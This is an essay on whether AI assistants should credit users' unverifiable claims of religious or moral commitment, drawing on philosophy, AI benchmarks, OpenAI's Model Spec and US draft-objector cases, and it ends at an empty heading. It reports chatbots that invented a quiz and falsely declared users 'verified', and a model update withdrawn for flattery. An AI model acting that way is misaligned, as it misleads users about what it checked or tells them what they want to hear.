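# Whether an AI should credit users' unverifiable claims of moral or religious commitment

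## What a statement of belief asks an AI to do

People sometimes cite their religion or conscience when they ask an AI assistant for something. A ChatGPT user may write "my faith requires this" about a recipe, a failing marriage, or something the assistant would normally decline to do. The assistant has to answer with only those words to go on. Courts and draft boards faced much the same difficulty with conscientious objectors, though they could call witnesses.

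A user makes a *stated commitment* by telling the assistant that they hold a moral or religious belief that bears on their request. The statement is *sincere* if the user does hold the belief, whether or not the belief is true. The assistant *credits* the claim if it answers as it would if it knew the user held the belief. It can do this without endorsing the belief. The *ordinary answer* is what the assistant would say to the same request if the user had mentioned no commitment. How far the crediting answer differs from the ordinary one, and who bears the consequences of a mistake, depends on what the user wants the statement to achieve. A user might say "My faith requires this" for any of four different purposes.

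### Four jobs for one sentence

At its simplest, a statement of belief expresses a preference. A user might ask for a lamb stew recipe and add that it must be halal, or permissible under Islamic law. The assistant then knows to leave out wine and bacon and to specify meat from a halal butcher. Anyone could get the same recipe by asking for it, so her claim gives her no special access, and no harm is done if she isn't Muslim. If she is Muslim and the assistant doubts her, she gets a recipe for a dish she can't eat or has to answer questions about her religion.

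A stated commitment can also set the framework for advice. A Catholic husband who mentions his faith when asking whether to leave an unhappy marriage wants advice that starts from his Church's view of marriage as a lifelong bond. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse an assistant's advice is for such users when it does not know their religion. The study put 555 first-person dilemmas from seven religious and philosophical traditions and a secular control to five AI models, then used a follow-up message to push each model towards the answer the user wanted. Two AI judges scored the advice from −1 (against the user's tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion from that tradition would endorse). In the Catholic and Sunni Muslim cases, the average score after the push was −0.03 when the models knew nothing of the user's religion. It rose to +0.40 with one added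 line describing the user as a practising Catholic or Muslim who wants to live by their faith, and to +0.71 with a one-page guide to the tradition.

Some of the answers behind those averages might seem tactful to a secular reader. A woman whose mother had died fourteen months earlier asked for help reworking her budget to pay for weekly sessions with a medium. The model Qwen3-235B, which had not been told she was Catholic, added the sessions to her budget, although the Catholic Catechism explicitly rejects consulting mediums. In another case, a new employee's weekly client meeting clashed with Friday congregational prayer. The model Inkling correctly explained that the prayer is an obligation, but then treated it as a preference by calling missing it "a strategic choice".

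These scores are hard to read as a measure of the harm done by disbelieving users. In one conversation GPT-5.6 Terra had been told that the user was a practising Catholic who held the medical proxy for a dying father and whose siblings favoured assisted dying. Its first answer followed Church teaching, steered the family towards palliative care, and scored +1. The user then asked it to set the faith aside and say what was sensible. It did so, and the score fell to −1. Kadous and colleagues count this as a failure because they judge by the tradition's texts, but a user who asks for the faith to be left out has arguably withdrawn the commitment. Their figures therefore show the loss to someone who really does want to live by the tradition. The researchers stipulated that commitment in the added line, so no model had to judge whether it was true. Crediting a commitment the user doesn't hold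 does less harm. A man who left the Church years ago would get Catholic advice he has no use for, and he could say so in his next message.

AI models seldom bring up religion unless the user does. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) put 150 everyday questions about matters such as grief, forgiveness and infidelity to 27 models, and only about 8% of the answers mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader. The 1,125 American adults they surveyed thought, on average, that answers to such questions might well include a religious reference. The researchers chose the 150 questions from a set of 343 because the gap between the models' answers and people's expectations was widest there, so the 8% figure understates how often models mention religion across ordinary questions. The rate is still low enough that a believer who wants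 a religious framework would do well to ask for it.

A statement of belief matters more when the user wants an exception to a default. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranks its rules by who may override them. Users can change many defaults without stating a belief. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the default against swearing. A belief could make a difference only against a rule that users can't change just by asking, such as the rule against reproducing copyrighted song lyrics. Suppose a choir leader says that her faith requires her congregation to sing a certain modern hymn, and asks for the full text. If she is sincere, a refusal means she has to buy the hymnal, but if she isn't, granting the exception harms the songwriter and gives other people who want free lyrics a reason to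 fake the same belief. OpenAI's rule makes no exception for religion, so the choir leader gets the same refusal as anyone else.

Finally, a user may offer the belief as evidence that they mean no harm. Suppose someone asks how to cut a sheep's throat quickly and cleanly, and explains that it is for the sacrifice at Eid al-Adha. The user is offering context that makes an innocent reading of the request more likely, not arguing that religion outranks a rule. The user no longer bears most of the risk. If the assistant rejects a true explanation, an observant man may do the job badly and the sheep may suffer. If it believes a liar, it may help someone who enjoys hurting animals.

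OpenAI already lets non-religious context that its models cannot verify change their answers in some cases but not others. Its models should refuse tips for getting away with shoplifting, but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could pose as a shopkeeper. The company accepts that risk as a matter of human misuse. It is stricter about political persuasion. When a user describes himself as a 41-year-old father of two daughters and asks the model to change his vote, it should offer only general arguments, because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be its target.

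### Four questions that are easy to run together

In most real requests, a statement of belief does several of these jobs at once. For example, a man with diabetes asks for a meal plan so that he can fast from dawn to sunset during Ramadan. His religion determines the mealtimes and the kind of advice he wants. His mention of it is also some evidence that he is not hiding an eating disorder. His statement raises four separate questions, and people arguing about whether to credit such claims often make the mistake of answering one question and acting on another.

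An assistant can draw up a meal plan for a user's religious fast without deciding whether God commands the fast. OpenAI gives a more general reason for staying out of such disputes in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. It argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The argument covers instructions of every kind, but it is especially strong for religious ones. It does not cover medical questions, such as whether the user can safely go a day without food on his dose of insulin, because his faith does not change the answer.

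Whether a user sincerely holds a belief is a separate question from whether their religion teaches it. Kadous and colleagues encountered this difference when they tried to write a standard for Protestants. They answered 50 ordinary pastoral questions using the authoritative texts of each of seven Protestant traditions, from Lutheran to Pentecostal, and the traditions disagreed in substance on 16% of the questions. A user who says "I'm a Protestant" therefore leaves a good deal about their beliefs unspecified, and they may be entirely sincere about a belief their own pastor would correct.

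A user's sincere belief that he ought to fast does not show how much fasting matters to him. Some people with that belief give up within days, while others would end up in hospital before they stopped. How much it matters to him affects how much he would lose if the assistant refused to help, and how hard the assistant should work to find a safe way for him to fast.

A user's sincerity doesn't matter when a request would be fine from anyone or wrong from anyone. A man may sincerely believe that he must punish a brother who left the faith, but his belief gives an assistant no reason to find the brother's address. An assistant could give a timetable of meals before dawn and after sunset to a user with no religion, so doubting a user's faith is no reason to refuse one. The hard cases are those in which the right answer depends on what the user believes.

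### Why a chat cannot settle sincerity

In those cases it matters whether the user means it, but the claim is *unverifiable*, meaning that no check the assistant can make within the conversation would settle the question. A belief is a state of mind, and the chat contains only text, which an unbeliever can type as easily as a believer. Whether liars can be detected from their wording is an empirical question for later.

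Quizzing users on doctrine is a poor way to check a claim of faith. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), a study of how chatbots handle claims of insider identity, describes a similar test. Two of the chatbots, Qwen and Mistral, correctly said they could not authenticate anyone, but then made up a test of technical knowledge, marked it themselves and declared the user verified. Such a test can measure the user's knowledge but not establish their identity, since the model chose the questions and judged the answers with nothing outside the chat to compare them against. A quiz on the catechism is also a poor measure of belief, because a theology student who lost his faith years ago would pass it, while a devout woman who never studied theology might not.

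Users can lie to an AI about their age or profession, just as they can about their beliefs, but age and profession leave records outside the conversation. According to OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT for Clinicians, an American doctor or pharmacist needs a valid NPI (the number that identifies health-care providers in the United States) and a licence that an outside company can verify to sign up. OpenAI wrote in *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* that it was beginning to use a model that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor, so that it could apply safeguards for teenagers automatically. That prediction is only a guess, but a birth certificate could prove it wrong.

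No credential can verify a belief. A baptismal certificate shows that someone was baptized, and a letter from an imam shows that the imam thinks well of them, but neither proves what the person believes. Conduct over many years is better evidence, and courts consider it when they test sincerity, but an assistant rarely sees any. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may know that a user has asked for halal recipes since last winter, which is some evidence, although it still consists of things the user typed. Few believers would want a technology company to keep a register of people's beliefs.

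### How often the question comes up

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, found that devout people do turn to AI on moral matters, so how an AI should treat their statements of belief is a practical question. The team, led from Boston College, ran two preregistered surveys of American adults, recording its hypotheses before collecting the data. The first had 348 participants in March 2025 and the second had 347 in September 2025, with quotas to balance sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Participants reported how religious they considered themselves, how often they prayed and attended services, and how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, on a scale from "never" to "once a day or more".

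More religious participants asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlation with self-described religiosity was 0.21 in the first study and 0.27 in the second. The correlation with prayer and attendance was 0.31 and 0.33, and it held up after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics. A correlation of that size accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked, so many devout participants never ask a chatbot for moral advice.

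Zheng and colleagues then looked for what might explain the link. They estimate that a general habit of seeking moral advice accounts for roughly seven-tenths of the association in the first study and a little under half in the second. People who pray and attend services more also consult more of the other sources on the questionnaire, such as friends and family, as well as the chatbot. A tendency to regard chatbots as trusted authorities on morals accounts for about a fifth of the association in each study. However, the participants rated all of this themselves on similar scales at a single sitting, so people who give high ratings to everything would produce some of the same pattern. A single survey also cannot show that religion causes the behaviour. Well over half of each sample was Christian, and each included just four Muslims and four Jews.

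Earlier experiments by Keisha Cutright had a similar result. Thinking about God made people more willing to take an AI's recommendation over one from their peers, as Duke's Fuqua School of Business reported in *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), which collected users' accounts from online discussions, describes a motive that the Boston College surveys do not show. Some people, including one who wrote "I'll take AI over nothing," used a chatbot to work through religious texts because they had no teacher within reach.

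None of this research measured how often believers tell the assistant what they believe, and the surveys had no question about it. But OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in early 2026. Even a small share of them would state a very large number of commitments, and for nearly all of these the assistant has to decide immediately whether to believe the user.

There are four main views on what an AI should do with a statement of belief. It could take users at their word, as people mostly do with one another, unless something in the conversation contradicts the claim. It could first test sincerity, with questions like those a court puts to a claimant, and credit only the claims that pass. It could ignore sincerity and give whatever answer would be acceptable no matter who had sent the request. Or it could ask for more support as the *stakes* rise, meaning how bad and how lasting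 the result of wrongly crediting the claim would be, and for whom. On this last view, a bare statement is enough for a request about lamb stew but far from enough when a third person could get hurt.

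## The case for taking users at their word

When a user mentions that she keeps kosher, an assistant that takes users at their word gives her kosher recipes without asking for proof. If she later asks how to crisp bacon for her own breakfast, the assistant has reason to reconsider, though she may only be less strict than it assumed. The case for this approach draws on three philosophical arguments, none of them written about chatbots.

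### Who knows what a person believes

People are usually the best authority on their own beliefs. If a man says he believes in the resurrection of the dead, his neighbour may doubt the doctrine, but she would need unusual grounds to deny that he believes it. Philosophers call this first-person authority, and Donald Davidson tried to explain it in his 1984 paper *First Person Authority*. Suppose a speaker and a listener both know that the speaker holds the sentence "Wagner died happy" to be true. The listener still has to work out what the speaker means and could get it wrong. The speaker generally can't make that mistake, because what his words mean depends largely on how he regularly uses them. So he normally knows what he believes, while the listener has to infer it.

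An assistant has less evidence about a user than most listeners have about a speaker, and it understands religions imperfectly. *JaleesBench* (2026), a study of AI assistants as spiritual company, reports that the best model on an earlier test of Islamic law answered correctly only 68% of the time. If a model with that record doubted a Muslim because her practice didn't match its understanding of Islam, the model could easily be wrong.

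However, Davidson assumes that the speaker holds the sentence true. His argument explains why such a speaker is unlikely to be mistaken about his own belief, but it gives no reason to rule out lying, which is the larger worry for an assistant.

People are also less reliable about matters related to their beliefs, such as their conduct, than about the beliefs themselves. In 1993 the sociologists Kirk Hadaway, Penny Long Marler and Mark Chaves estimated that Americans went to church about half as often as they told pollsters. A user's claim that he never misses Mass therefore deserves less trust than his claim to be Catholic.

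People can also be wrong about their reasons for acting. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Someone who says "My faith requires this" is also partly giving a reason. A man may truly believe that his Church forbids divorce and still be staying in his marriage mainly because he can't afford to leave.

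### Belief as the ordinary default

In his 1993 paper *Content Preservation*, Tyler Burge argued that people are entitled to accept what others present as true, provided they understand it, "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". On his view, the listener doesn't first have to show that the speaker is honest or reliable. Roughly, he reasoned that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that a rational source is, other things being equal, a source of truth, because part of the function of reason is to reach the truth and present it to others. Burge compared this with memory. Someone working through a long proof relies on remembering the earlier lines without first proving that her memory works.

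Burge accepts that people lie, but he argues that a listener needs particular grounds for suspecting a lie, beyond the mere possibility of one. This is because a liar puts his own interests ahead of reason's general function of presenting the truth.

If Burge is right, an assistant doesn't need statistics on Catholics' honesty before taking a user's word that they are Catholic. Assistants already treat other personal details this way. When a user mentions a nut allergy or a teenage son, the assistant assumes it's true and answers accordingly. An assistant that accepted the allergy but asked for proof of a religious diet would hold believers to a stricter standard.

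In her 1994 essay *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker objected to this kind of default. She argued that a listener has to keep assessing the speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence, and that a general right to believe people would be a licence for gullibility. The two positions often lead to much the same result in person, because people notice a shifty manner without trying, but they lead to different results in a chat, where the assistant sees only words.

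Burge's conclusion also concerns what a listener may believe, but an assistant has to decide what to do. A pharmacist can believe a stranger who says he has lost his prescription and still refuse to give him morphine. Burge's default is enough when a user asks for a recipe, because acting on a false statement would do almost no harm, but it doesn't settle how much support a riskier request needs.

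### Disbelief as an injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker describes *testimonial injustice*, which occurs when a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of a prejudice about the speaker's social identity. Her main example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man on trial in Alabama for a rape he did not commit. He tells the truth, but the white jurors cannot bring themselves to believe him. He loses his freedom and then his life, but Fricker argues that the jurors also wrong him as a knower by denying him the standing to pass on what he knows, which is part of being a reasoning person.

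An assistant could do something similar on a smaller scale if it told a hobby farmer how to slaughter a sheep cleanly but questioned the motives of a Muslim who asked the same thing while preparing for Eid. Language models have absorbed the stereotype that would produce this. In 2021 Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou had GPT-3 complete a sentence that began "Two Muslims walked into a", and 66% of the completions involved violence, though GPT-3 is now long out of date.

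More recent evidence of uneven treatment comes from the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, a group of researchers at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities. One of its papers, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), examines the guidance that models give about different faiths. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reports that when the consortium tested models on questions about religious conversion, every model steered users towards some beliefs and away from others. The models favoured Catholicism, Sikhism and the Baha'i faith, and leaned against Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The tests did not measure whether models credit users' claims about their own faith, but a model that leans against Jehovah's Witnesses when discussing conversion might also be slower to accept a Witness's explanation of why she refuses blood.

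Fricker wants listeners to notice when prejudice has lowered their trust in a speaker and to raise it to where it would otherwise have been. This doesn't require them to believe everyone, and it leaves open how much doubt all speakers should face. An assistant could ask every user the same question before helping with a dangerous task without committing testimonial injustice, as long as it took an atheist's conscience as seriously as a bishop's.

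### OpenAI's rule "Assume best intentions"

OpenAI built a default of trust into its Model Spec under the heading "Assume best intentions". In the version of October 2025, OpenAI gives its models three assumptions to apply when a request is ambiguous:

- Users have goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person, so the model should avoid unnecessary clarifying questions.
- Users mean well, so the model should read their requests helpfully and respectfully.
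- Users have a weak preference for self-actualization, kindness, the pursuit of truth and the general flourishing of humanity, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

The rule concerns what users want and why. It doesn't tell a model to believe everything people say about themselves, so it supports crediting a stated commitment only indirectly. Its advice against unnecessary questions counts against quizzing a user about doctrine before giving him a Lenten menu. The assumption about the average person can mislead, though. The average American eats pork and would accept a blood transfusion, and a user's statement of faith helps an assistant correct guesses like these.

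In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI says the model should write the plan, and counts it as a violation if the model opens with questions about the ethics of selling tobacco. By the same reasoning, a model shouldn't ask a woman to justify wearing a headscarf before it helps her choose one.

The assumptions "serve as defaults only" and can never override instructions from a higher authority, such as OpenAI's fixed safety rules. For instance, the model should not give a precise recipe for methamphetamine in any context. A good purpose doesn't excuse a forbidden means either. When a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the model should decline and offer help with an appeal. It would presumably treat a religious purpose the same way. OpenAI also tells its models not to let a user's moral arguments, such as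 a warning that thousands will die, change how they interpret higher-level rules. A model can therefore learn something about the user from a statement of conscience, but it shouldn't reinterpret those rules because of it.

OpenAI has revised the Spec at least three times since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18, and the August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values, which it lists in both the release note and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. None of the three release notes mentions "Assume best intentions", but the October note, which appears in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, refers to adjusting "some behavioral defaults" without naming them.

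In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and judges them similar in philosophy and in practice. He notes that OpenAI cut some language about kindness, one of the preferences the 2025 rule attributed to users. He also quotes a new passage close to the idea of first-person authority, in which OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision.

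### How models respond to religion and to stated beliefs

Trusting users by default matters more because they would otherwise mostly get answers that ignore their religion. Models rarely mention religion overall, but the rate varies somewhat by subject, as shown by the consortium's figures for three groups of questions, reported by Axios.

| Subject of the question | How often Americans expected religion in the answer | How often models mentioned it |
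|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

According to the summary in *JaleesBench*, the models bring up religion more readily on abstract questions about existence than in the practical, personal situations where people rely on it most. David Wingate, one of the researchers, told Axios that the models encourage people to talk to parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not to pastors, rabbis or imams.

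These gaps partly reflect how the researchers chose their questions. Wingate and colleagues used written instructions to sort real chat messages, keeping a question only if a good reply would probably draw on religion. Critics could reply that a good answer to a question about lying to a friend needs no religion. The studies also measure what models do unprompted, so they don't show whether a model would credit a user who stated her faith. The FaithfulBench results are better evidence on that point, since one line describing the user as a practising believer improved the advice considerably.

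A different kind of test measures whether a model can recognise that a user believes something. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek models, for a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. *Belief in the Machine* (2024), an earlier paper on the same test, distinguishes verifying a belief, which means judging whether it is true, from confirming it, which only requires recognising that the person holds it. For example, a user might say that he believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, then ask whether he believes it. The right answer is yes, even though the capital is Canberra.

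According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. The models tended to correct the user's facts instead of acknowledging the belief. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

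The same models did much better with other people's beliefs. When the question was what "Mary" believes, the newer models' accuracy dropped by only 1.6% if the belief was false. They could evidently tell a belief from a fact, so the problem was how they treated the person they were talking to. The first-person question is also odd, which may explain part of this. People who say "I believe that Sydney is the capital" usually want to know if they are right, and hardly anyone asks a chatbot to confirm that they hold a belief they have just stated.

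The study shows that a model can fail to acknowledge a user's belief because it disputes the belief instead. The same could happen to a believer whose doctrine a model treats as unscientific. But the study's figures don't measure how today's assistants treat religious users. The false beliefs in the test were factual errors, whereas the doctrine of the Trinity can't be marked true or false against an answer key. The models are also old, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

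### Accepting a belief without agreeing with it

Critics of taking users at their word worry more about the opposite failure, an assistant that tells people whatever they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company blamed training that gave too much weight to users' short-term feedback. People like to hear that they are right, and few convictions matter more to them than their religious and moral ones. A model instructed always to accept that users hold the convictions they claim might also start telling them those convictions are true.

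Defenders reply that accepting that a user holds a belief is separate from judging whether the belief is true. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness is about to have surgery and asks how to explain to the surgeon that she won't accept a transfusion. The assistant can accept that she believes God forbids it without taking a view on whether God does. It can help her prepare what to say and suggest that she ask about techniques for reducing blood loss. It should also tell her plainly that refusing blood could kill her if she bleeds heavily, because leaving that out would be flattery.

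OpenAI uses a similar distinction in its mental-health guidance. In its release notes for October 2025, it says that models should respond to users who show signs of delusion or mania by acknowledging their feelings "without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas". If a man says that his neighbours are demons, the assistant should accept that he believes this and is frightened. Disputing that he believes it would be pointless, and agreeing with him could endanger the neighbours.

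The distinction between answering within a faith and agreeing with it is harder to maintain over a long conversation. An assistant that spends months answering a user's questions within the terms of his faith may never say anything false, yet he could reasonably take its silence for agreement. Raising doubts about the faith in every answer would be insulting and, for most users, unnecessary. The assistant should speak up when a belief leads to a factual claim that could hurt someone, and answer honestly if the user asks what the evidence supports.

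Sometimes believing the user is a reason to refuse. Suppose a father says that prayer has healed his diabetic daughter and asks how to wean her off insulin. No child is in danger if he is only testing the chatbot, but if he means it, she could die within days. An assistant that takes him at his word should refuse, and should urge him to keep giving her insulin and call her doctor.

The reply to the charge of flattery doesn't help when a user asks for an exception that could harm other people and that only a real believer should have. Suppose a nurse in a care home asks for a letter requesting a religious exemption from her employer's vaccination rule. The assistant can easily avoid endorsing her theology, but saying "I accept that you believe this" still assumes she is sincere, which is the point in doubt. If she is sincere, the letter presents an honest objection that her employer must weigh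 against the risk to residents. If she has made the belief up, the assistant has helped her deceive her employer, and frail residents may bear that risk as a result. The employer is better placed to judge her sincerity because it can question her and look at her past conduct.

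## The case for testing sincerity, as courts do

An employer that doubts a nurse's religious objection to a vaccine can ask her how long she has held it. Defenders of testing think someone should check sincerity whenever a belief entitles one person to something others can't have. The military draft is their clearest example. An army that needs a fixed number of men will replace each objector, so a man who fakes an objection to war sends another man in his place. He also endangers the exemption, because legislators may abolish it if they think anyone can claim it.

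Harlan Fiske Stone, who interviewed conscientious objectors during the First World War and later became Chief Justice of the United States, supported both exemptions for conscience and tests of sincerity. In 1919 he wrote that nothing short of the state's self-preservation should justify violating a person's conscience, a passage Justice Tom Clark quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Seeger* (1965). In 1944 Stone voted to uphold the convictions of two religious leaders who, the jury found, had raised money by professing beliefs they did not hold.

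### Three Supreme Court cases

Edna Ballard and her son Donald led the "I Am" movement and claimed the power to heal the sick. Prosecutors charged them with mail fraud. The trial judge told the jurors to ignore whether the claims were true and to decide only whether the Ballards honestly believed them. The jury convicted them, but an appeals court ordered a new trial because it thought the jurors should also have considered whether the claims were true.

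In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices overturned that ruling and held that the First Amendment bars a jury from deciding whether a religious belief is true. Justice William O. Douglas wrote for the majority that if a jury could try the Ballards' doctrines, it could try the beliefs of any sect. The majority did not decide whether the judge had been right to let the jury rule on sincerity. It sent the case back to the appeals court, and two years later the Supreme Court dismissed the indictment because the courts had kept women off the juries. Later judges have nonetheless treated *Ballard* as the origin of the rule that courts may test sincerity but not truth.

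Stone dissented because he would have let the convictions stand. He thought people could lie about their state of mind just as they could about their health. Justice Robert Jackson thought the case should never have gone to trial. His dissent, reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*, is still the main argument against testing sincerity at all. He argued that the best evidence of whether people believe what they say is whether it was true in their experience, so a jury that may not consider truth loses its best evidence about sincerity. Jackson added that jurors with no religious experience would be "almost certain not to believe" someone who described one. He also pointed out that belief comes in degrees. Some Christians read literally what others read as allegory, and Jackson did not know how much doubt a preacher could have before his preaching became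 fraud.

Jackson's first point applies best to reports of miracles and visions. It is weaker when people say what their religion requires of them, as users of an AI assistant mostly do. A juror can doubt a man's claim to keep the Sabbath if he works every Saturday, without deciding whether God commanded a day of rest.

Clark relied on inconsistencies of this kind in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Witmer v. United States* (1955). Philip Witmer, a Jehovah's Witness who worked in a hat factory, asked his draft board in January 1951 to exempt him as a farmer. He promised to grow food for the war effort, although nobody had worked the farm for 23 years except to feed the family. In the same papers, he claimed to be a conscientious objector and wrote that the exemption for ministers did not apply to him. When the board turned him down, he claimed to be a minister and quit the factory.

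The officials who reviewed his objection disagreed. The FBI's report included statements that he seemed "very religious and very sincere", and the hearing officer recommended exempting him. The Department of Justice thought his inconsistent statements and his offer to help the war effort ruled out an exemption. The appeal board also refused to exempt him, and a court convicted him when he would not join the army.

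The justices upheld the conviction without deciding whether Witmer was sincere. The law let them overturn the board only if its decision had "no basis in fact", and they thought his changing claims gave it one. "Even firemen become dubious after two false alarms," Clark wrote. Careful people can reach opposite conclusions about one man's sincerity. The hearing officer had interviewed Witmer, while his superiors at the department worked from the file and disagreed with his conclusion. An assistant is usually in the department's position, because it can compare a user's statements but can't meet the user.

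*Seeger*, ten years later, widened the range of beliefs that could qualify. American law had once based exemption on religious membership. In 1864 Congress exempted men whose denominations forbade them to bear arms, and in 1917 members of well-recognised pacifist sects. A draft board could check such a claim by writing to the church. In 1940 Congress dropped the membership requirement and asked only that the objection come from "religious training and belief", which it later defined as belief in a relation to a Supreme Being.

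Daniel Seeger told his draft board that he preferred to leave the question of God open. He described a "religious faith in a purely ethical creed" and cited Plato, Aristotle and Spinoza. The authorities accepted that he was sincere but rejected his claim to be a conscientious objector because he did not profess belief in a Supreme Being. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour, holding that a sincere and meaningful belief qualifies if it fills the same place in a person's life as belief in God does for someone who clearly qualifies. Boards may not reject a belief because they find it incomprehensible, and they must give great weight to a person's own statement that it is part of their religious faith. They must still decide whether the person truly holds it, which Justice Clark called "the threshold question of sincerity".

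After *Seeger*, draft boards could no longer turn people away for lacking an orthodox belief in God, so they had to rely more heavily on judging each person's sincerity. Jakobson's case, which the Court decided together with Seeger's, shows how a board can confuse whether a person is sincere with whether his belief qualifies. A hearing officer had found both that Jakobson was insincere and that his belief was only a personal moral code. The appeal board rejected his claim without giving a reason. The appeals court could not tell whether the board thought he was lying or thought his belief didn't count, so it ordered the charge dismissed. When an assistant turns down a religious request without explanation, the user likewise cannot tell whether it doubted their sincerity or decided their belief didn't count.

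### What tribunals count as evidence

By 1971 a draft objector had to pass three tests, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in the case of the boxer Muhammad Ali. He had to oppose war in any form, his opposition had to come from religious training and belief, and he had to be sincere. On sincerity, boards and courts have used several kinds of evidence:

- **Conduct over time.** Seeger spent his spare hours working for the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation.
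- **Consistency.** Witmer promised to help the war effort and later said that the boy who makes the snowballs is as responsible as the boy who throws them.
- **Timing.** The Justice Department held it against Ali that he claimed to be an objector only when military service was imminent.
- **Earlier expression of the belief.** The objector's form asked whether he had stated his views in public. Witmer answered that he had not, and the Court counted his lack of such evidence against him.
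- **Demeanour.** The Court noted that nothing in the record described Witmer as shifty or evasive.
- **Witnesses.** An objector could bring them to his hearing, and the FBI made its own inquiries.

None of these is conclusive. The government later conceded that Ali was sincere, and his timing has an easy innocent explanation, since few people apply for an exemption before they need one.

Employers in the United States use a similar list but start by trusting the employee. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, advises them to assume that a request for a religious exemption is sincere unless they have an objective reason for doubt. Such reasons include conduct markedly at odds with the belief, suspicious timing (as when an employee has already asked for the same benefit on other grounds), and an exemption that would appeal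 to people without the belief. Draft boards questioned every objector, but an employer who follows this guidance questions only a few employees. An assistant could copy the employer's practice by taking users at their word and testing their sincerity only when it has an objective reason for doubt.

### How judges slide from sincerity into doctrine

*Ballard* assumes that judges can examine a believer's sincerity without examining the religion. Mohammadi argues in *Sincerity, Religious Questions, and the Accommodation Claims of Muslim Prisoners*, a 2020 *Yale Law Journal* note, that in practice judges often examine the religion too. In dozens of US federal cases brought by Muslim prisoners over matters such as food, grooming and worship, Mohammadi found judges who asked religious experts what Islam requires, looked for support in Islamic texts, or asked whether other Muslims thought the practice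 necessary. Prisoners whose claims matched Islamic doctrine were more likely to win.

These cases don't show how prisons treat most believers. Mohammadi cites a survey of prison chaplains which found that prisons usually approve requests for religious texts, special diets and visits from spiritual leaders, so courts mostly see the disputed requests. A close reading of dozens of rulings also can't measure how often judges turn to doctrine, but it does show that they find doctrine hard to avoid, and *Witmer* shows why. The justices remarked that a Jehovah's Witness who claims to be a minister would not normally arouse suspicion, because Witnesses regard all members as ministers. A board that didn't know this would mistake an ordinary Witness for a liar.

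Mohammadi proposes that judges openly assess whether a religious claim is plausible, as they already do without saying so. Suppose a prisoner says that as a Muslim he needs a five-course dinner every night. On the official view, a judge who doubts him has to find that he doesn't believe it. Mohammadi would have the judge ask whether a person of that religion would plausibly need such a dinner. The judge then doesn't have to determine what the prisoner believes, and can reject absurd claims quickly.

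A plausibility test measures how well a claim fits a religion, but the exemption exists to protect the individual believer. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled for Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness who had left his job because he would not make turrets for tanks. He could easily have lost under a plausibility test, because another Witness at the plant saw nothing wrong with the work. The Court refused to decide which of them understood their faith correctly.

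Plausibility would be the easiest test for an assistant to apply, because it was trained on a great deal of theology and can compare a claim with it in seconds. But chatbots also explain religious law to anyone who asks, so a user could easily pass the test by learning in one conversation what to claim in the next. The people most likely to fail would be sincere believers with unusual views and those whose religion the model gets wrong.

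A further difficulty is that consistency and timing, though useful evidence against liars, also count against anyone who has converted, lapsed or reconsidered. Mohammadi describes the case of Domineque Ray, a Muslim on death row in Alabama. The state let prisoners choose death by nitrogen instead of lethal injection if they asked before a deadline. Ray missed it, and explained that at the time he had thought his religion forbade him to choose how he would die, because the choice resembled suicide. He later consulted an imam, changed his mind and asked for nitrogen. The district court attributed the change to "personal preference", and Alabama executed him by lethal injection in February 2019.

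### Whether objectors should have to give reasons

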